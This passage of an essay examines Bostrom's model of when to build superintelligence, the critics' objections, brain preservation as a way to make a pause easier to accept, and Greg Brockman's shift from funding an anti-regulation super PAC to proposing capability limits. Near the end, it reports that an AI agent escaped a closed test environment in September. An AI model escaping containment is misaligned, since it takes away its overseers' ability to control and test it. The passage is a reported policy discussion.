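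Other critics objected to what the model leaves out. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that besides long lives for themselves, living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours waiting, but noted that people also want their parents to live, which favours moving quickly. He added that he was exploring one moral view and didn't claim it was the right one.

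Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, thought the view too implausible to be worth exploring in this way. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully hold, and that governments do far more for living citizens than for distant descendants. Both points are fair, but neither shows that people are indifferent to extinction, and most surely aren't.

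Another reader tested how much a little concern for future people would lengthen the wait. If everyone gave up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, the eight-month wait would become 11 years, and they would still expect to live about 1,000 years. Bostrom's short waits therefore depend on giving future people almost no weight.

The most uncomfortable objection is that Bostrom's simplest model would also support killing 97 per cent of people for certain if the remaining 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the share of humanity that dies, and in this case average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. He answered that the model shows only when the average goes up, and that a higher average doesn't make a gamble acceptable. This defends the arithmetic well, but it leaves little reason to use the 97 per cent limit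 in an argument about policy.

Another commenter noted that the average also doesn't show who would get the treatment. If the world's 3,000 or so billionaires were the only people to live to 1,400, the average remaining lifespan would rise by about four hours. Everyone else would gain no extra years, so for them even a very small risk of extinction would not be worth taking.

### Preserving brains while waiting

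Some advocates of brain preservation think it could make slower AI development easier to accept, because people who died during a pause might not be lost for good. Soon after a person dies, technicians would preserve the brain with chemicals, cool it and store it. Long-term memories seem to depend mainly on the connections between neurons, so if these stay intact, future doctors might be able to revive the person or recreate the mind in software.

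Researchers who favour brain preservation surveyed neuroscientists, whose median estimate of the chance that a well-preserved brain would keep its long-term memories was 40 per cent. Doctors typically gave a 25 per cent chance that a preserved patient could ever be revived. These are guesses, since nobody has seen the procedure work, but preservation could be useful even if the odds are poor. If everyone who died had a 25 per cent chance of revival, the break-even point for a year's delay would fall from 0.76 percentage points to 0.57.

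The argument is strongest against people who expect the most from AI. An AI that could make old bodies young again might well be able to repair a preserved brain, so anyone who cites the first possibility as a reason to hurry should take the second seriously. But no technology could restore memories the brain had already lost.

The bigger problem is that almost nobody signs up for preservation. If only one in 100 dying people did, the break-even point would hardly move. Replying to a reader who raised the idea, Bostrom said there was a decent chance that current methods already preserve enough, but he thought the social obstacles were formidable. He expected people to accept treatments for ageing more readily. His paper notes that if ordinary medical progress were clearly going to produce such treatments without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AI to become safer.

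### Brockman's own position

Brockman has paid to influence this argument. He and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Andreessen's firm also backs it. In *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, Yildirim (2026) described the group's campaigns against candidates who wanted stricter rules for AI or a halt to new data centres.

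The couple paid the first $25 million, but on 30 September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that they would not pay the rest. In June, Brockman had told colleagues on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible that the group had become such a distraction. He did not say in that message that he had changed his mind about regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) used internal messages to show the pressure from staff, some of whom had donated to a rival group.

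By the end of November, Brockman was publicly asking for limits on AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a post that he and Altman published on 30 November, 26 days after the talk at WSJ Tech. They wrote that when an AI agent got out of a closed test environment in September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a while, "at a real competitive cost". They wanted shared rules so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind.

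Under their proposal, AI companies would agree on how far their systems may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. Perplexity is easy to measure, but how well a model predicts text is weak evidence of whether it will obey people.

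The proposal resembles one of Bostrom's later models, in which the best plan is to choose when to launch based on safety test results instead of fixing a date in advance. But Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to those that didn't. They left it to society to decide how far AI should surpass people. In an earlier statement with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, they had similarly said that the public should set the limits democratically and that superintelligence was worth building despite the risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

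In the November post, Altman and Brockman went further and wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future. Someone who follows Bostrom's simplest model would reject this, because never building it could mean everyone now alive dies of old age or disease. Brockman can consistently believe both that AI could make death a choice and that keeping control matters more. In the published quotations from WSJ Tech, he doesn't mention regulation or the pace of development, and no source shows that he meant the remark as an argument for faster development.
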